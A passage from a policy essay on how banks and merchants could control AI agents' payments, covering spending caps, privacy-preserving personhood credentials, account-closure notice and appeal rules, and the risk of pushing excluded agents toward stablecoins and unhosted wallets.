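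A low cap limits an agent's growth. At $200 a month, an agent can rent an H100 chip for only about a ninth of the time. Renting the chip all month would take ten such accounts. Tiered accounts therefore work only if banks can stop one person from opening dozens of them, which is hard to do without asking for names.

### Proving something without giving a name

Cryptography offers a way to do this. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed "personhood credentials", which let somebody prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. The same technique could prove that an agent has authority to spend. For the developer it might work like this:

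1. The developer's bank, which has already seen a passport, signs a credential for the agent. It covers web hosting, up to $200 a month.
2. At the checkout, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the hosting company that a licensed bank signed a valid credential, without disclosing the developer's name or account.
3. The proof contains a code that is always the same for this developer at this hosting company, but different at every other company. The company can block all the developer's agents at once. It can't compare notes with other shops to follow the developer around.
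4. The proof may also contain the developer's name in encrypted form, which only a court or another agreed body can open.

The fourth step is the controversial one because the developer has to trust whoever holds the decryption key, and governments may want to use that key more often than they promised. Without this step, the hosting company can still cut off an agent, but no one can identify the principal from the proof.

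A personhood credential can't show that its owner is in charge of the agent using it. Somebody on RentAHuman offered $150 for a verified account, and people would presumably rent out a credential for a similar sum. A limit of one credential per person would at least mean that fifty agents needed fifty helpers. Banks would still need their own identity checks, because the credentials don't include names. The scheme suits hosting companies and shops, which now have to ask for either a passport or nothing.

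### Getting an account back

Any system that produces 111 false alarms for each correct one needs a quick way to undo them. American banks have often told customers that confidentiality prevents them from explaining why they closed an account. But the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), from FinCEN and the bank regulators, says that a bank may discuss the transactions that worried it, including their dates and amounts. The bank may also say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, but it can't reveal that it filed a suspicious activity report. The statement is only a clarification, so banks can still choose to say nothing.

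EU residents have a right to a basic payment account, but a bank must refuse to open one if doing so would break anti-money-laundering law. In Britain, payment firms generally have to give 90 days' notice and a proper reason before ending contracts made since late April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. The US Treasury's strategy also suggested longer notice for charities and money-transfer companies, according to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023).

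A temporary hold on an agent's payments seems better than ninety days' notice, which would be far too slow if the agent is sending fake invoices. The hold should leave the principal's own card working and lapse after a day or two unless the bank finds something wrong. Most of the 9,999 honest customers would then face a short delay. The bank should send its explanation to the verified principal, because a criminal could otherwise have an agent file a thousand appeals and work out from the answers how to avoid the next alert. Some criminals would still learn something from the explanation.

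### Where excluded agents would go

The remittance companies and charities mostly kept operating after they lost their banks, but with less supervision. An agent could switch to an unhosted wallet more easily than they found other channels, provided its suppliers accepted stablecoins. As long as few hosting companies do, an excluded developer will probably go back to pasting a card number into the agent's instructions. The bank would then see an ordinary customer and know less than if it had accepted the agent openly.

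Shutting out honest users could lead more suppliers to accept stablecoins. Suppose tighter rules shut out 10% of a million agent accounts, and half of those users move to unhosted wallets and want to pay for hosting in stablecoins. Hosting companies would have 50,000 new customers, nearly all of them harmless, so more companies would find it worthwhile to accept stablecoins. The 100 harmful agents could then buy from the same companies. They would also be harder to spot, because holding an unhosted wallet would no longer be unusual.

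Stablecoin issuers could still freeze harmful agents' wallets, so moving agents from banks to stablecoins wouldn't put them entirely out of reach. But it would replace a bank's knowledge of whom an agent acts for with an issuer's power to freeze an address. That is clearly a worse way to oversee honest developers' agents, and it would be hard to justify even for harmful ones unless the stricter rules had first caught a good many of them.
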